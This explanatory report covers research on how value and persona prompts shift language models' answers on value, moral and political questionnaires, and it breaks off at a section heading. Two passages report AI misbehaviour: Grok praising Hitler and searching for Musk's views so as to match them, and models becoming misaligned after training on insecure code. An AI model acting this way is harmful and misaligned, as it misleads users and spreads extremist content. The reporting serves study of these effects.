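# How far prompted value instructions change what language models say and do

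## What are prompted values, and how is their effect measured?

Prompted values are the values that a language model expresses or acts on because its prompt instructs it to. A large language model is a program that produces text one small piece (a "token") at a time, and the prompt is the text it starts from. A company may prompt its sales assistant to put honesty before revenue, or a psychologist may prompt a model to simulate a few hundred survey respondents who disagree with one another. To measure how far such instructions succeed, researchers have borrowed most of their tools from the psychology of human values.

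In this report, a model's "values" are systematic patterns in its responses, which need not imply an inner life. *Large language model psychometrics* (Ye, Jin and colleagues, 2025), a review of psychological testing applied to these models, uses words like this in the same sense.

### Training, prompts and the trained default

A language model's behavior comes from two stages of training. In pre-training, the model learns to predict the next token in a very large body of books, articles and web pages. The resulting base model continues whatever text it receives. In post-training, developers train this model further on examples that people have written or annotated, or on people's ratings of its answers, until it follows instructions and has the manner and priorities of an assistant.

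Both stages leave tendencies behind, so a finished model asked how much loyalty matters will usually answer even with no instruction about values. That answer is part of its trained default, which is what the model says or does without a value prompt or persona prompt. Defaults differ a good deal between models. In *Moral Susceptibility and Robustness under Persona Role-Play in Large Language Models*, Costa, Alves and Vicente (2025) gave a questionnaire on morality to fifteen models from 2024 and 2025. On its scale for concern about harm, which runs from 0 to 5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged 2.0 and GPT-4o Mini averaged 5.0. An instruction that brought both models to 4 would have raised Claude Sonnet 4.5's score and lowered GPT-4o Mini's, so a prompt's effect means little without a measurement of the default.

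A prompt acts on a model without altering it. Put in words, the formula that Ye and colleagues give for text generation is

P(next token | text so far) = f(text so far; θ)

where θ stands for the model's weights, the billions of numbers that training sets and that stay fixed while people use the model. A prompt changes "text so far" and leaves θ alone. A system prompt, the text that a developer usually places before the conversation to set how the model should behave, works in just this way: it sits at the front of the text and bears on the probability of every token that follows. Take it away, start a new conversation, and the trained default is back. One complication is that post-training is also what makes a model treat such text as an instruction to follow, where a base model might simply carry on writing in the same vein. The default and the responsiveness to prompts come out of the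 same weights.

### Value prompts and persona prompts

A value prompt tells the model which values to hold or put first, for example, "When the two conflict, put public safety above personal freedom." A persona prompt describes a person or character and tells the model to be, or answer as, that persona. Costa and colleagues began each prompt with "You are roleplaying as the following persona:" and added one of a hundred descriptions, such as "a 70-year-old veteran who served at Camp Holloway".

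This difference affects how researchers can score the answers. A value prompt names the value the model should express, so they can check the answers against it. The description of the veteran names no values, so the model has to infer them from what its training text associates with old soldiers, and nobody can say what the correct score for this veteran's concern with fairness would be. Studies of persona prompts therefore tend to report how much the answers changed or how closely they resemble those of real people, and rarely whether the model followed the prompt.

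Some prompts are hard to classify as either persona prompts or value prompts. In *Do LLMs Have Consistent Values?*, Rozen, Bezalel and colleagues (2024) used a prompt they call a Value Anchor, which consists of "Answer as a person that is" followed by a phrase such as "obeying all rules and laws". Grammatically this is a persona prompt, but the person has no trait except the value, so in practice it functions as a value prompt. The same study also tried personas with only a title and a surname, and fuller ones with an age, a gender, an occupation and a hobby.

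With either kind of prompt, it is an open question whether the model adopts the requested values or plays a part while its trained tendencies remain. If it is playing a part, those tendencies should still affect its behavior in some situations, perhaps in a task the prompt did not cover or late in a long conversation.

### The Schwartz values and the Portrait Values Questionnaire

Much of the work on models uses the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory of values. Schwartz (2022) describes values as desirable goals that motivate action and apply across situations, and that each person ranks by importance. He distinguishes ten values. Self-direction and stimulation concern independence and novelty, while security, conformity and tradition concern order and preserving the past. Power and achievement concern a person's own standing, and hedonism concerns their own pleasure. Benevolence is care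 for the people one is close to, and universalism extends that care to everyone and to nature.

The ten values form a circle. Neighbouring values are compatible, meaning that one act can serve both, while opposite values conflict. Two oppositions organise the circle: openness to change against conservation, and self-enhancement against self-transcendence (concern for the welfare of others). *A Repository of Schwartz Value Scales with Instructions and an Introduction* (Schwartz, 2021) explains that the circle is a continuum, which researchers may divide as finely as they like. A refined version has 19 values instead of ten.

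The circle is useful for studying prompts because it predicts changes in values that the prompt doesn't mention. If a prompt asks for tradition and the model's answers follow the same pattern as a person's, conformity and security should also rise, while stimulation and hedonism should fall. If the model is merely echoing the prompt, only tradition should rise.

The Portrait Values Questionnaire (PVQ) measures these values indirectly. Each item describes a person in a sentence or two, and respondents rate how similar that person is to them. For example, "It is important to her never to annoy anyone" measures conformity. Schwartz chose this format because people can recognise their values in a comparison even when they can't describe them in the abstract. The revised version, the PVQ-RR, has 57 items, three for each of the 19 values. Rozen and colleagues gave each of six models, including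 GPT-4, Gemini Pro and two sizes of Llama 3.1, all 57 items at once to rate from 1 ("not like me at all") to 6 ("very much like me").

"Like me" is an odd phrase to use with a language model that has no persona. When the prompt contained only the questionnaire's instructions, the models tended either to give nearly the same answers on every run or to rate items for the same value inconsistently. So even a model's trained default can be hard to measure with this questionnaire.

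### The Moral Foundations Questionnaire

The PVQ concerns what people want from life. The Moral Foundations Questionnaire (MFQ), which Graham, Nosek and colleagues (2011), in *Mapping the Moral Domain*, introduced, concerns what they count as right and wrong. It rests on a theory that moral judgment grows out of five sets of intuitions, or foundations:

- Harm/care is about sparing others from suffering.
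- Fairness/reciprocity is about equal treatment and returning what one owes.
- Ingroup/loyalty is about standing by one's group.
- Authority/respect is about honouring social hierarchy.
- Purity/sanctity covers both the avoidance of contamination and the protection of sacred things.

Respondents rate how relevant a consideration is to a moral decision in fifteen of the 30 items ("Whether or not someone was cruel"). In the other fifteen, they rate how much they agree with a statement ("I am proud of my country's history"). Both kinds of item use a six-point scale, which Costa and colleagues number from 0 to 5. A foundation's score is the average rating of its items.

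Researchers widely use the MFQ, but its five-part structure has weak support even in people. *Remapping the foundations of morality* (Zakharin and Bates, 2021) reports that the original five-factor model scored 0.82 on a standard index of fit, below the usual threshold of 0.95. The paper's own analysis, on samples totalling 11,496 people, favoured seven foundations, with purity separate from sanctity and loyalty to one's clan separate from loyalty to one's country. A single "loyalty" score for a model therefore combines two kinds of loyalty that are distinct in humans. They may or may not be distinct in models. Ye and colleagues treat this question as fundamental for the field, since a construct such as "values" may not mean the same thing in a model as in a person.

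### Stated values, judgments and actions

Suppose a system prompt tells an assistant to put honesty first. A researcher could ask the assistant how important honesty is, and the answer would be a stated value. She could ask whether a doctor did wrong by hiding a bleak prognosis from a frightened patient, and the answer would be a judgment about a case. Or she could put the assistant in charge of a shop's email and see whether it tells a customer that an order will be late. The assistant's choice is evidence of its acted-on values, which are the values its actions favour, whatever it says about itself.

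These tests differ greatly in difficulty. The model can pass the first just by paraphrasing the prompt. In the doctor's case, it has to put honesty ahead of kindness. In the shop, nobody has mentioned honesty since the system prompt, and the model has to apply it while doing something else.

Schwartz writes that almost any action bears on several values at once, and that a value influences what a person does only when it is both important to that person and relevant in the situation. There is no reason to expect values and actions to be more closely linked in models than in people.

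Studies often fail to separate these outcomes. Costa and colleagues describe their analysis as a view of how personas shape "moral behavior", but they collected ratings on the MFQ, and none of its items involves doing anything. The MFQ also mixes two of the outcomes, since its relevance items call for self-description while some of its agreement items come close to judgments.

### Three ways to measure an effect

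The simplest measure is the change in a mean score. Across their fifteen models, Costa and colleagues found that the mean purity score rose from 1.95 with no persona to 4.40 when the models answered as a traditionalist who believes that Christmas belongs only in December. Authority rose from 2.55 to 4.58, and fairness fell from 4.41 to 3.61. They singled out this persona because its effect was large, so these changes don't indicate the effect of a typical persona. A change in the mean is easy to interpret because it is in the questionnaire's units, but it can mislead, because a prompt that made a model more agreeable in general would raise every mean without changing any priority.

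Changes in rank avoid that problem. If a prompt raises a model's rating of benevolence from 4 to 5, of power from 2 to 3, and of every other value by one point, all the means rise but the order stays the same. Rozen and colleagues first centre the scores by subtracting the session's average rating from each one, then sort the 19 values from highest to lowest. Psychologists also prefer relative scores because, according to Schwartz, a person's attitudes and behaviour go with the trade-off between competing values, which absolute ratings can hide. But ranks don't show how far apart the values are. Two values at 4.1 and 4.0 can trade places after a trivial shift, while a gap of three points can shrink to almost nothing without changing the ranks.

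The share of variance is harder to interpret. It is the part of the differences in a set of scores that goes with one factor, such as the prompt or the model. Take two models, A and B, and two prompts, X and Y:

| | Prompt X | Prompt Y |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 1 | 5 |
| Model B | 3 | 7 |

The overall mean is 4. The squared distances of the four scores from it are 9, 1, 1 and 9, so the total variation is 20. Replacing each score with the average for its prompt, 2 under X and 6 under Y, puts every entry 2 away from the overall mean, and the squared distances then add up to 16. The prompt therefore accounts for 16 of the 20 units of variation, or 80%. The same calculation with the averages for the models, 3 for A and 5 for B, gives 4 of 20, or 20%.

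If we replace prompt Y with a more extreme one, under which A scores 9 and B scores 11, the models are still exactly 2 points apart under each prompt. But the total variation is now 68, of which the prompt accounts for 64. The prompt's share has risen to 94%, and the model's share has dropped from 20% to 6%.

A different pair of models can lower the prompt's share of the variance. If A scores 1 and 5, as in the table, and B scores 7 and 11, the prompt still moves each model by 4 points, but its share falls to 31%. The share depends on which prompts and models the researcher compares. A study with extreme prompts and similar models will find that prompts matter most, while one with mild prompts and dissimilar models may find that models do, even if every model responds to a given prompt in the same way in both studies.

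The model's share of the variance can also mislead when models respond differently to the same prompt. If prompt Y moves model A from 1 to 5 and leaves model B at 3, both models average 3, so the model's share is zero. The prompt accounts for half of the variance, and the combination of prompt and model, which statisticians call an interaction, accounts for the other half. Someone who read only the model's share would conclude that the choice of model made no difference, even though the prompt worked only on model A.

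Small samples inflate these shares as well. Costa and colleagues grouped their fifteen models into six families by developer and measured how much of the variation between models the family explained. Family explained 96% of the variation (on a logarithmic scale) in how steady a model's ratings were when it answered repeatedly as the same persona. It explained 54% of the variation in how much ratings differed from one persona to another. But with fifteen models in six groups, randomly shuffled labels would explain 36% on average, and by the study's own test, a share of 54% or more would occur by chance about one time in seven. The models also varied little on this second measure, since personas moved the ratings of the most affected model only 1.6 times as far as those of the least affected.

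## How far do prompts move answers to value questionnaires?

A one-sentence instruction can make a model score the values it asks for far above all the others. Kovač, Sawayama and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models as Superpositions of Cultural Perspectives*, measured this gap in sixteen models, from Ada, a small early OpenAI model, to GPT-4. A typical prompt was "You are a person attributing extremely more importance to high individualism". For the Portrait Values Questionnaire (PVQ), they used four such prompts, one for each quarter of the Schwartz circle (openness to change, self-enhancement, conservation and self-transcendence). The model then answered the questionnaire one question at a time. The team repeated most of the tests 50 times with the answer options shuffled, to cancel out any preference for an option's position.

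They rescaled the ratings to run from 0 to 1 and computed what they call perspective controllability:

controllability = mean score of the requested values − mean score of all the other values

The final score is the average over the prompts. A model that ignored the prompts would score about zero whichever values training had led it to favour, because those values would raise its score under one prompt and lower it under the others. To score 1, a model would have to give the top rating to every requested value and the bottom rating to everything else.

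The team did the same with a personality test and a questionnaire on cultural values such as individualism and uncertainty avoidance. The table covers seven of the models and gives each one's best result across the different ways of delivering the prompt.

| Model | Schwartz values | Cultural values | Personality |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 (March 2023) | 0.68 | 0.18 | 0.38 |
| GPT-3.5 (June 2023) | 0.68 | 0.20 | 0.40 |
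| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 0.52 | 0.26 | 0.38 |
| Zephyr 7B | 0.55 | 0.12 | 0.25 |
| Upstage LLaMA 66B Instruct | 0.52 | 0.27 | 0.39 |
| LLaMA 65B | 0.09 | 0.08 | 0.11 |
| Ada | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

On the PVQ's scale from 1 to 6, a controllability of 0.68 is a gap of 3.4 points. The same version of GPT-3.5 had less than a third of that controllability on cultural values, where GPT-4 did better, so a model's responsiveness on one questionnaire is a poor guide to its responsiveness on another. Model size doesn't reliably predict responsiveness either, since Zephyr, with 7 billion weights, scored slightly higher than GPT-4 on the PVQ. No single way of giving the instruction (in the system prompt or the user's message, in the second person or the third) worked best for every model and questionnaire.

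A model would lose points on this measure if its ratings for neighbouring values rose together, as people's tend to, because every neighbour outside the requested group would count against it. High controllability is therefore evidence that the model follows the prompt, and a perfect score would require a more exaggerated value profile than people tend to have.

### Shifts that nobody asked for

Kovač and colleagues also tested prompts containing text unrelated to values. They gave the March 2023 version of GPT-3.5 the opening paragraph of a Wikipedia article on a type of music, such as jazz or gospel, and then a question from the PVQ. In a second experiment, the question came at the end of a short conversation about chess, grammar or jokes. In a third, the question appeared inside computer code or a configuration file.

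The conversations and the formats shifted all ten Schwartz values by a statistically significant amount, and the music paragraphs shifted every value except power. For example, the model rated benevolence, universalism and self-direction lower when the question was written as C++ code than in an ordinary chat. With 50 shuffles per condition, even a small shift will be statistically significant. It is more informative that many of the shifts were larger than those psychologists have measured in people over years, including eight years of early adulthood.

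The team uses these results to argue that a model should be thought of as a "superposition of perspectives" rather than as an individual with values of its own. Training text comes from many people and communities, and every prompt brings out some perspective from that mixture, whether or not the prompt's writer intended it. A perspective is broader than a character, since even an automatically generated log file has one. If this is right, the trained default is also a perspective, the one that a plain prompt brings out.

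The experiments give good reason to distrust results from a questionnaire given to a model in only one context. But they don't show whether a model's answers vary around a stable centre, as a person's moods might, and the main demonstration used only one version of GPT-3.5.

### Anchoring one value moves its neighbours

If context changes a model's answers this easily, a well-chosen context might make them as consistent with one another as one person's answers would be. Rozen and colleagues tested this with their Value Anchor prompt, which tells the model to answer as a person with one stated priority. They took the wording of the anchors from a different values questionnaire, so the model could not succeed just by matching phrases in the PVQ. Each model completed the PVQ 300 times with each type of prompt.

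The anchored value received the highest score. The values next to it on the circle scored nearly as high, and those on the far side scored lowest. Averaged over all the anchors, the scores around the circle roughly followed a sine wave, although Gemma 2 9B fitted this pattern less well than the other five models. The prompt had mentioned only one of the 19 values, so the models did more than repeat it.

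This pattern also produces human-like correlations between values. Suppose an anchor about obeying rules leads to ratings of 6 for conformity, 5 for security and 2 for stimulation, while an anchor about excitement leads to ratings of 2, 3 and 6 for the same values. Across the two sessions, conformity and security rise and fall together, while stimulation moves in the opposite direction. With anchors from all around the circle, every pair of neighbouring values becomes positively correlated and every pair of opposite values becomes negatively correlated.

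To compare these correlations with those of people, Rozen and colleagues mapped each model's values, placing strongly correlated ones close together. They aligned each map with one based on 53,472 people from 49 cultural groups and summed the squared distances between matching values, so a lower total means a closer fit. The figures below come from runs at a temperature of 0.7. Temperature controls how much randomness goes into a model's choice of each token.

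| Model | Questionnaire only | Value Anchor | Demographic details | Written persona | Name |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.88 | 0.22 | 0.74 | 0.22 | 0.28 |
| Gemini Pro | 0.69 | 0.11 | 0.75 | 0.28 | 0.57 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.57 | 0.16 | 0.47 | 0.58 | 0.57 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.44 | 0.10 | 0.22 | 0.40 | 0.44 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.82 | 0.11 | 0.16 | 0.32 | 0.12 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 0.64 | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.25 | 0.19 |

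The models wrote the written personas themselves, in two or three sentences each, describing, for example, a 25-year-old marketing manager who is passionate about her career. These personas worked as well as the anchors for GPT-4 but no better than the bare questionnaire for Llama 3.1 8B. For Gemma 2 27B, a prompt giving an age, a gender, a job and a hobby did marginally better than an anchor, but the anchors worked more consistently.

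Some of that advantage comes from the design. A set of anchors that covers the whole circle guarantees that the simulated people will differ in the values that the map compares, whereas a surname may barely change a model's values. Prompts made less difference to the average ranking of the values. For many combinations of model and prompt, that ranking correlated above 0.8 with the human one, so an average can look human even when the individual simulated respondents don't.

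### Susceptibility and robustness

A persona prompt works poorly if the answers hardly differ between personas, or if they change each time the same persona gets the same question. Costa and colleagues measured both with the Moral Foundations Questionnaire. They asked each of 100 personas all 30 questions ten times, or 30,000 requests for each of the fifteen models. Each request contained a single question, so earlier answers could not influence later ones.

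For persona p and question q, let μ_pq be the mean of the ten ratings and σ_pq their standard deviation, a measure of how far they typically lie from that mean. The first step towards what the study calls moral susceptibility is to find how widely the personas' means spread on each question:

τ_q = √[ (1/100) · Σ_p (μ_pq − μ̄_q)² ]

Here μ̄_q is the average of the 100 means. Susceptibility, S, is the average of τ_q over the 30 questions.

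In a simpler case with only two personas, a priest's mean rating on a question is 5 and a gambler's is 1. The average of the two is 3, and each lies 2 points away from it. The squared distances are both 4, so their average is also 4. The spread on this question is the square root of that average, or 2 rating points.

Moral robustness, R, concerns repetition within one persona:

R = 1/σ̄

where σ̄ is the average of σ_pq over all 3,000 pairs of persona and question. Because R is an inverse, its values are easier to understand after turning them back into rating points. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the highest robustness, about 108, which means an average standard deviation of about 0.01. DeepSeek V3, Grok 4 and Grok 4 Fast were lowest at about 3.3, or 0.30 points. When nine of ten ratings agree and the tenth is one point off, the standard deviation is 0.32. Grok 4's figure is thus roughly what one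 stray answer in ten on nearly every question would produce. Claude Sonnet 4.5's would take one stray answer in ten on only about 3% of the persona–question pairs.

Susceptibility varied much less, from 0.66 for GPT-4o Mini to 1.04 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. In all fifteen models, changing the persona moved a typical rating by roughly two thirds of a point to one point on the scale from 0 to 5. Even in Grok 4, this spread (0.77) was more than twice the variation between repeated answers. The two measures were also unrelated across models (a correlation of −0.03). Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example, answered almost identically every time as a given persona, but its answers differed between personas about as much as the average model's did. Getting the same answer to a repeated question therefore doesn't show whether another persona would change it.

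The huge range in robustness partly reflects the temperature, which Costa and colleagues set to 0.1. A model assigns a score to each possible rating, and the odds between two ratings are e^(gap/T), where gap is the difference in their scores and T is the temperature. Suppose a model is choosing between a 3 and a 4. With a gap of 0.3, the odds at this temperature are about 20 to 1 and the standard deviation is 0.21. With a gap of 0.9, the odds are about 8,100 to 1 and the standard deviation is 0.011, so tripling the gap makes the model 19 times as robust. This fits the study's tests on five OpenAI models, whose robustness values drew further apart as the temperature fell. Their susceptibility changed much less.

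In all fifteen models, fairness ratings varied less between personas than ratings did on average across the whole questionnaire. Personas may have less influence on fairness than on other moral concerns, but the scale could also be responsible, because fairness scores were already high with no persona and had little room to rise.

### Does pre-training or post-training set these properties?

Rozen and colleagues leave open whether models learn how values fit together in pre-training or in post-training. Costa and colleagues, by contrast, infer that post-training mainly determines robustness, because models from the same developer were very similar in robustness. They also infer that pre-training mainly determines susceptibility, because all the models were fairly similar in susceptibility. On their account, every developer's pre-training text describes a veteran or a priest in much the same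 way, and post-training leaves these associations largely intact.

The evidence for this is indirect because the study compared different finished models, not one model at two stages of training. Developers differ in both pre-training data and post-training, so a family resemblance could come from either. For susceptibility, the argument relies on finding no clear difference between families (p = 0.137), but a test on so few models could easily have missed a real one. Families could also be similarly susceptible because every developer post-trains its models to follow instructions, including the instruction to play a persona.

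In the first table above, LLaMA 65B, a base model, had a controllability of 0.09 on the PVQ. A LLaMA model of about the same size, which the company Upstage had trained to follow instructions, reached 0.52. The comparison is imperfect because a base model may just be bad at multiple-choice questions, and controllability isn't the same as susceptibility. Still, it counts against the idea that post-training has little effect on how far a prompt moves the answers.

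A more direct test is to train a finished model further and give it the same persona questions again. Costa and Vicente (2026), in *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, did this with GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, Qwen3 235B and Qwen3.5 397B. They trained one copy of each model on insecure code, which tends to make a model misbehave on unrelated prompts too, and another copy on secure code. Training on insecure code raised susceptibility in all four models, by 37% to 112%. Since the copies of a model share the same pre-training, pre-training can't have fixed their susceptibility permanently. Training two Qwen models on other harmful data (bad medical advice, risky financial advice or advice about extreme sports) raised susceptibility by only 4% to 16%, and several of these increases were small compared with their margins of error.

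Training on insecure code reduced robustness by 75% on average, and the average standard deviation of the ratings grew to roughly four times its original size. Training on secure code reduced robustness by 60%, and the standard deviation grew to roughly two and a half times its original size. This fits the first half of the original inference, since even harmless training late in a model's development can disturb its robustness. It doesn't show that post-training created that robustness.

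The experiment also shows a weakness in using susceptibility to measure how well a model plays personas. GPT-4o gave the most extreme ratings, 0 or 5, in 19% of its answers before the extra training and in 73% after training on the insecure code. When personas answer only in extremes, their mean ratings are far apart and S is high, even if the personas have become cruder. A model that rated everything 5 as the priest and 0 as the gambler would have a susceptibility of 2.5 but would imitate both poorly. Costa and Vicente interpret the rise in their figures as a sign that the models had become worse at representing personas. A general breakdown is an unlikely explanation, because the models still followed simple instructions and showed no detectable loss on a general knowledge test.

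### Situations instead of instructions

People also reveal their priorities under pressure, and a prompt can describe that pressure without naming a value. In *Do LLMs Have Values?*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave 106 models 242 items from the World Values Survey, an international survey of social and political attitudes, in 625 contexts. The contexts covered every combination of four kinds of pressure (economic conditions, social norms, risk to the community and social hierarchy), each at five levels. They then converted the answers into scores on the ten Schwartz values.

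Power, stimulation and hedonism moved most in response to the contexts, while benevolence and universalism hardly moved, much as fairness stayed steady in the persona study. Social norms had a significant effect on eight of the ten values and hierarchy on six. Across the five levels, stronger descriptions had stronger effects at first, but the response flattened as the pressure grew and sometimes reversed. A curve fitted the shifts better than a straight line for all ten values. When models reasoned step by step before answering, their overall sensitivity to context fell by about 12%, although they became 13% more sensitive to risk.

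The conversion into Schwartz values is a weak point. Five language models decided which values each survey item measures, and four of them were also being tested. All five agreed that an item about how important friends are in life measures stimulation and conformity, though benevolence seems a better fit. Such errors could make one value look easy to shift with prompts and another look hard to shift.

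Zhang and colleagues conclude nearly the opposite of what Kovač and colleagues did in 2023. They see the shifts as movements around a stable core and conclude that models do have values, which they define as a lasting structure of preferences across contexts. They also found that most models' profiles were further from the nearest country's profile than any two countries' profiles were from each other. But averaging answers over 625 contexts will yield a centre for any model, even one with no core. The team's equations for the effects of context and reasoning, which accounted for about 60% of the variation in value scores, support their conclusion better. This result suggests that the models behave regularly, which is also compatible with the superposition view if contexts bring out perspectives in a regular way.

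The same study compared prompts with further training as ways to steer two small models, Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen2.5 7B, towards each of ten values. It counted a shift as sufficient if it was comparable to the typical difference between two countries on that value. From its first measurements, the team judged that five of the 20 combinations of value and model would need further training. On a second set of data, a prompt alone was enough in four of those five, and in 17 of the 20 overall. This undercuts the paper's claim that the value of power is too deeply rooted for prompts to shift, as does its report that a targeted prompt raised Qwen's power score from 0.44 to 0.85 on a 0-to-1 scale.

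Tradition was the only value that prompts failed to move far enough in either model, with shifts of about 0.19. Tradition may be harder to change than other values, but the traditionalist persona in the study by Costa and colleagues sharply raised scores for authority. The result could therefore also be specific to these two small models or to the survey items used to measure tradition.

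## How far do prompts move political answers?

On 6 or 7 July 2025 (reports differ), Elon Musk's company xAI gave Grok, its chatbot on the social network X, a new system prompt. The prompt told Grok to "assume subjective viewpoints sourced from the media are biased" and not to avoid "politically incorrect" views that it could substantiate (Quiroz-Gutierrez, *Users accuse Elon Musk's Grok of a rightward tilt*, 2025). These instructions name no party or policy, but users soon complained that Grok had moved to the right.

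According to The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok’s answers*, New York Times reporters put 41 political questions to Grok through its programming interface, using system prompts that xAI had used at different times. The questions came from NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago. When asked whether the left or the right had been more violent since 2016, Grok declined to answer "without neutral statistics" under the May prompt, but under the 6 July prompt it answered that the left had been associated with more violent incidents.

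By 11 July, after a further change, more than half of the answers had moved to the right, particularly those on government and the economy. About a third had moved to the left, mostly on social issues such as abortion and discrimination, according to the Times, as quoted by the data graphics site FlowingData. An average over all 41 questions would have hidden much of this movement.

If every test used the same underlying model, any differences in the answers came from the system prompt or from chance variation between runs. A version of Grok for businesses, which runs without these prompts, also gave more neutral answers. But the test can't show which sentence of a prompt mattered, and it can't fully recreate what people on X saw, because the public Grok drew on web searches.

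xAI cited those searches in explaining that month's failures. In early July, under the instruction to be politically incorrect, Grok had praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler", and xAI apologised and temporarily withdrew the prompt. A newer model, Grok 4, then had related problems, which xAI explained in a statement quoted by Willison (2025). When users asked for its surname, Grok 4 had none, searched the web and found a meme about the "MechaHitler" episode. When they asked what it thought, it searched for what Musk or xAI had said, to match the company's view, although by this account it had no instruction to adopt Musk's opinions. xAI responded by adding instructions, including one that answers must come from "independent analysis" and not from the stated beliefs of Musk, xAI or earlier versions of Grok.

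### Persona against model

In *Auditing Alignment Controllability in LLMs via Political Axes*, Bućan, Sočec and colleagues (May 2026) made a more controlled comparison. They tested GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, Grok 4.3, DeepSeek-Chat v3.1, Kimi K2 and Qwen3.6 Max Preview. Their twelve personas covered four directions (economic left, economic right, libertarian and authoritarian) at three strengths each. Each was a system prompt of 70 to 250 words that addressed the model as "you". The strongest economic-left persona, for instance, described all wealth as structural theft. Each model rated its agreement with 70 political statements ten times under each persona and ten times without one, which produced 63,700 answers in total.

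On the economic axis, the persona accounted for 88% of the variance, the model for 2.5%, and the interaction between the two for 8.4%. On the axis from progress to tradition, the corresponding shares were 93%, 0.7% and 5.1%.

The team concedes that the persona's share is high partly because they wrote the personas to span the political map. They argue that the model's tiny share is a real finding because a model that refused to move would have raised it. But a rigid model would mostly have raised the interaction, because the personas pull the other models in opposite directions and their averages end up near the middle anyway. The distances the models moved are better evidence that none of the seven was rigid. On scales from 0 to 100, they moved an average of between 24 points (DeepSeek) and 33 points (Kimi K2) from where they stood without a persona. A politically neutral persona of similar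 length moved DeepSeek by only 4 points, so prompt length wasn't the cause.

Bućan and colleagues also discuss an audit by Sakhawat and colleagues (2026) that found almost the reverse. The audit kept the persona fixed and varied the questionnaire's wording, so the choice of model accounted for more than 90% of the variance.

Some individual answers may not move even when the average effect is large. In *Measuring Political Stance and Consistency in Large Language Models*, Alali, Maasfeh and colleagues (2026) found that prompts changed models' stances on some issues, but that no technique they tried did so on the blockade of Qatar or the oppression of Palestinians. Among the models they examined, Grok-3-mini's positions were the most stable and Mistral-7B's the least.

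### Wording and randomness

Personas affect models' political answers, but so do features of a prompt that ought not to matter, such as the order of the answer options. Debevc, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating the digital spectrum*, measured both effects in four Gemma 3 models (1 to 27 billion weights) and four Qwen 3 models (4 to 32 billion). They used the Political Compass Test, a public questionnaire of 62 propositions with four levels of agreement and no neutral option. It scores respondents from −10 (left) to +10 (right) on an economic axis and from −10 (libertarian) to +10 (authoritarian) on a social one.

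Persona prompts could vary in ways including language, instructions, answer format and persona wording, which made 134,400 possible combinations. The team drew 300 of them, spread evenly over the options, for each model and persona at each of three levels of numerical precision.

The persona had by far the biggest effect in the larger models. Gemma 3 12B had an average economic score of −2.7 with no persona, +6.9 as a supporter of laissez-faire and −7.4 as a Marxist. Language, one of the strongest other influences, often shifted scores by 0.5 to 0.8 points. Longer persona descriptions moved the larger models further towards the economic extremes than short labels did, but made no difference to models with fewer than 8 billion parameters. The smallest model, Gemma 3 1B, stayed near the centre with every persona. This wasn't evidence of moderate views, because only about half of its answers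 went in the requested direction, as would be expected if it answered at random.

Debevc and colleagues used the probability that a model assigned to each answer to separate randomness in the answers from sensitivity to the prompt. At a low temperature, the model nearly always picks its favourite option, but small changes in the prompt can change which option that is. In the four largest models, total noise stayed roughly constant as the temperature changed. Identical answers at a low temperature can therefore make a measurement look more reliable than it is. The same caution applies to the near-perfect robustness of Claude Sonnet 4.5 in the persona study by Costa and colleagues, which used a low temperature.

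Politically loaded terms can change a model's answer even when the substance of the question stays the same. In *Framing the Narrative*, Macmillan-Scott, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) swapped contested terms for one another, which reversed the side a model supported in 16.9% of matched pairs for open-weight models and 4.2% for closed ones.

### Which positions can models take?

Early models could not play every political role. In *Is GPT-4 Less Politically Biased than GPT-3.5?*, Weber, Rutinowski and colleagues (2024) gave the March 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 the Political Compass Test 100 times in each of four assigned roles and 100 times with no role. The table shows the average scores, economic first and social second.

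| Assigned role | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| None | −6.59, −6.07 | −5.40, −4.74 |
| Libertarian left | −6.34, −6.47 | −6.11, −5.51 |
| Authoritarian right | 2.80, 3.84 | 3.06, 4.86 |
| Authoritarian left | −7.10, −2.95 | −6.37, 2.21 |
| Libertarian right | 2.06, 1.88 | 1.78, −3.02 |

GPT-4 scored in the correct quadrant all four times. The paper's text reports three misses for GPT-3.5, but its averages show two. GPT-3.5 stayed libertarian when prompted to be authoritarian left and became authoritarian when prompted to be libertarian right, though its economic score had the correct sign both times.

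Newer models show a weaker version of this pattern. In a follow-up experiment, Bućan and colleagues wrote personas that combined an economic position with a social one. All seven models came 6 to 13 points closer to their targets when the persona was left-progressive or right-traditional than when it was left-traditional or right-progressive. This may be partly because one statement in the questionnaire can count towards several axes.

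That explanation doesn't work for the Political Compass Test. Debevc and colleagues reconstructed its scoring and found that no proposition counts towards both axes. Yet their authoritarian-left persona worked only on the economic axis. Leaving out the 1B model, 74% of economic answers pointed left as requested, but only 48% of social answers pointed in the authoritarian direction, slightly below the 50% expected by chance. Refusals were too rare to affect the result. When the models wrote out their answers, some gave left-wing reasons for a libertarian choice. Gemma 3 27B's answer, for example, rejected "an eye for an eye" in favour of rehabilitation and described crime as partly a product of society. Perhaps the test's authoritarian propositions suit the authoritarian right better, in which case the models followed the persona more closely than their scores suggest. GPT-4's score of 2.21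 shows that an authoritarian-left position is at least reachable on this test.

Researchers also disagree about whether prompts work better in one direction. Bernardelle, Civelli and colleagues (2025), in *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models*, tested seven models and found stronger responses to right-authoritarian prompts than to left-libertarian ones. Bućan and colleagues attribute such findings to the models' starting positions, since a model that starts on the left has more room to move right. Their economic results fit this explanation. The strongest right-wing persona moved models by 52 points and the strongest left-wing one by 38, but the left-wing persona brought them closer to its target.

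The models' starting point could explain only part of their results on authority. On the 100-point scale between liberty and authority, they started near the middle, at about 56. The authoritarian persona moved them 50 points, almost to the end of the scale, while the libertarian persona moved them only 29. The models had 12 points more room to move towards authority than towards liberty, which could account for a little over half of that 21-point gap.

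### From moral values to political positions

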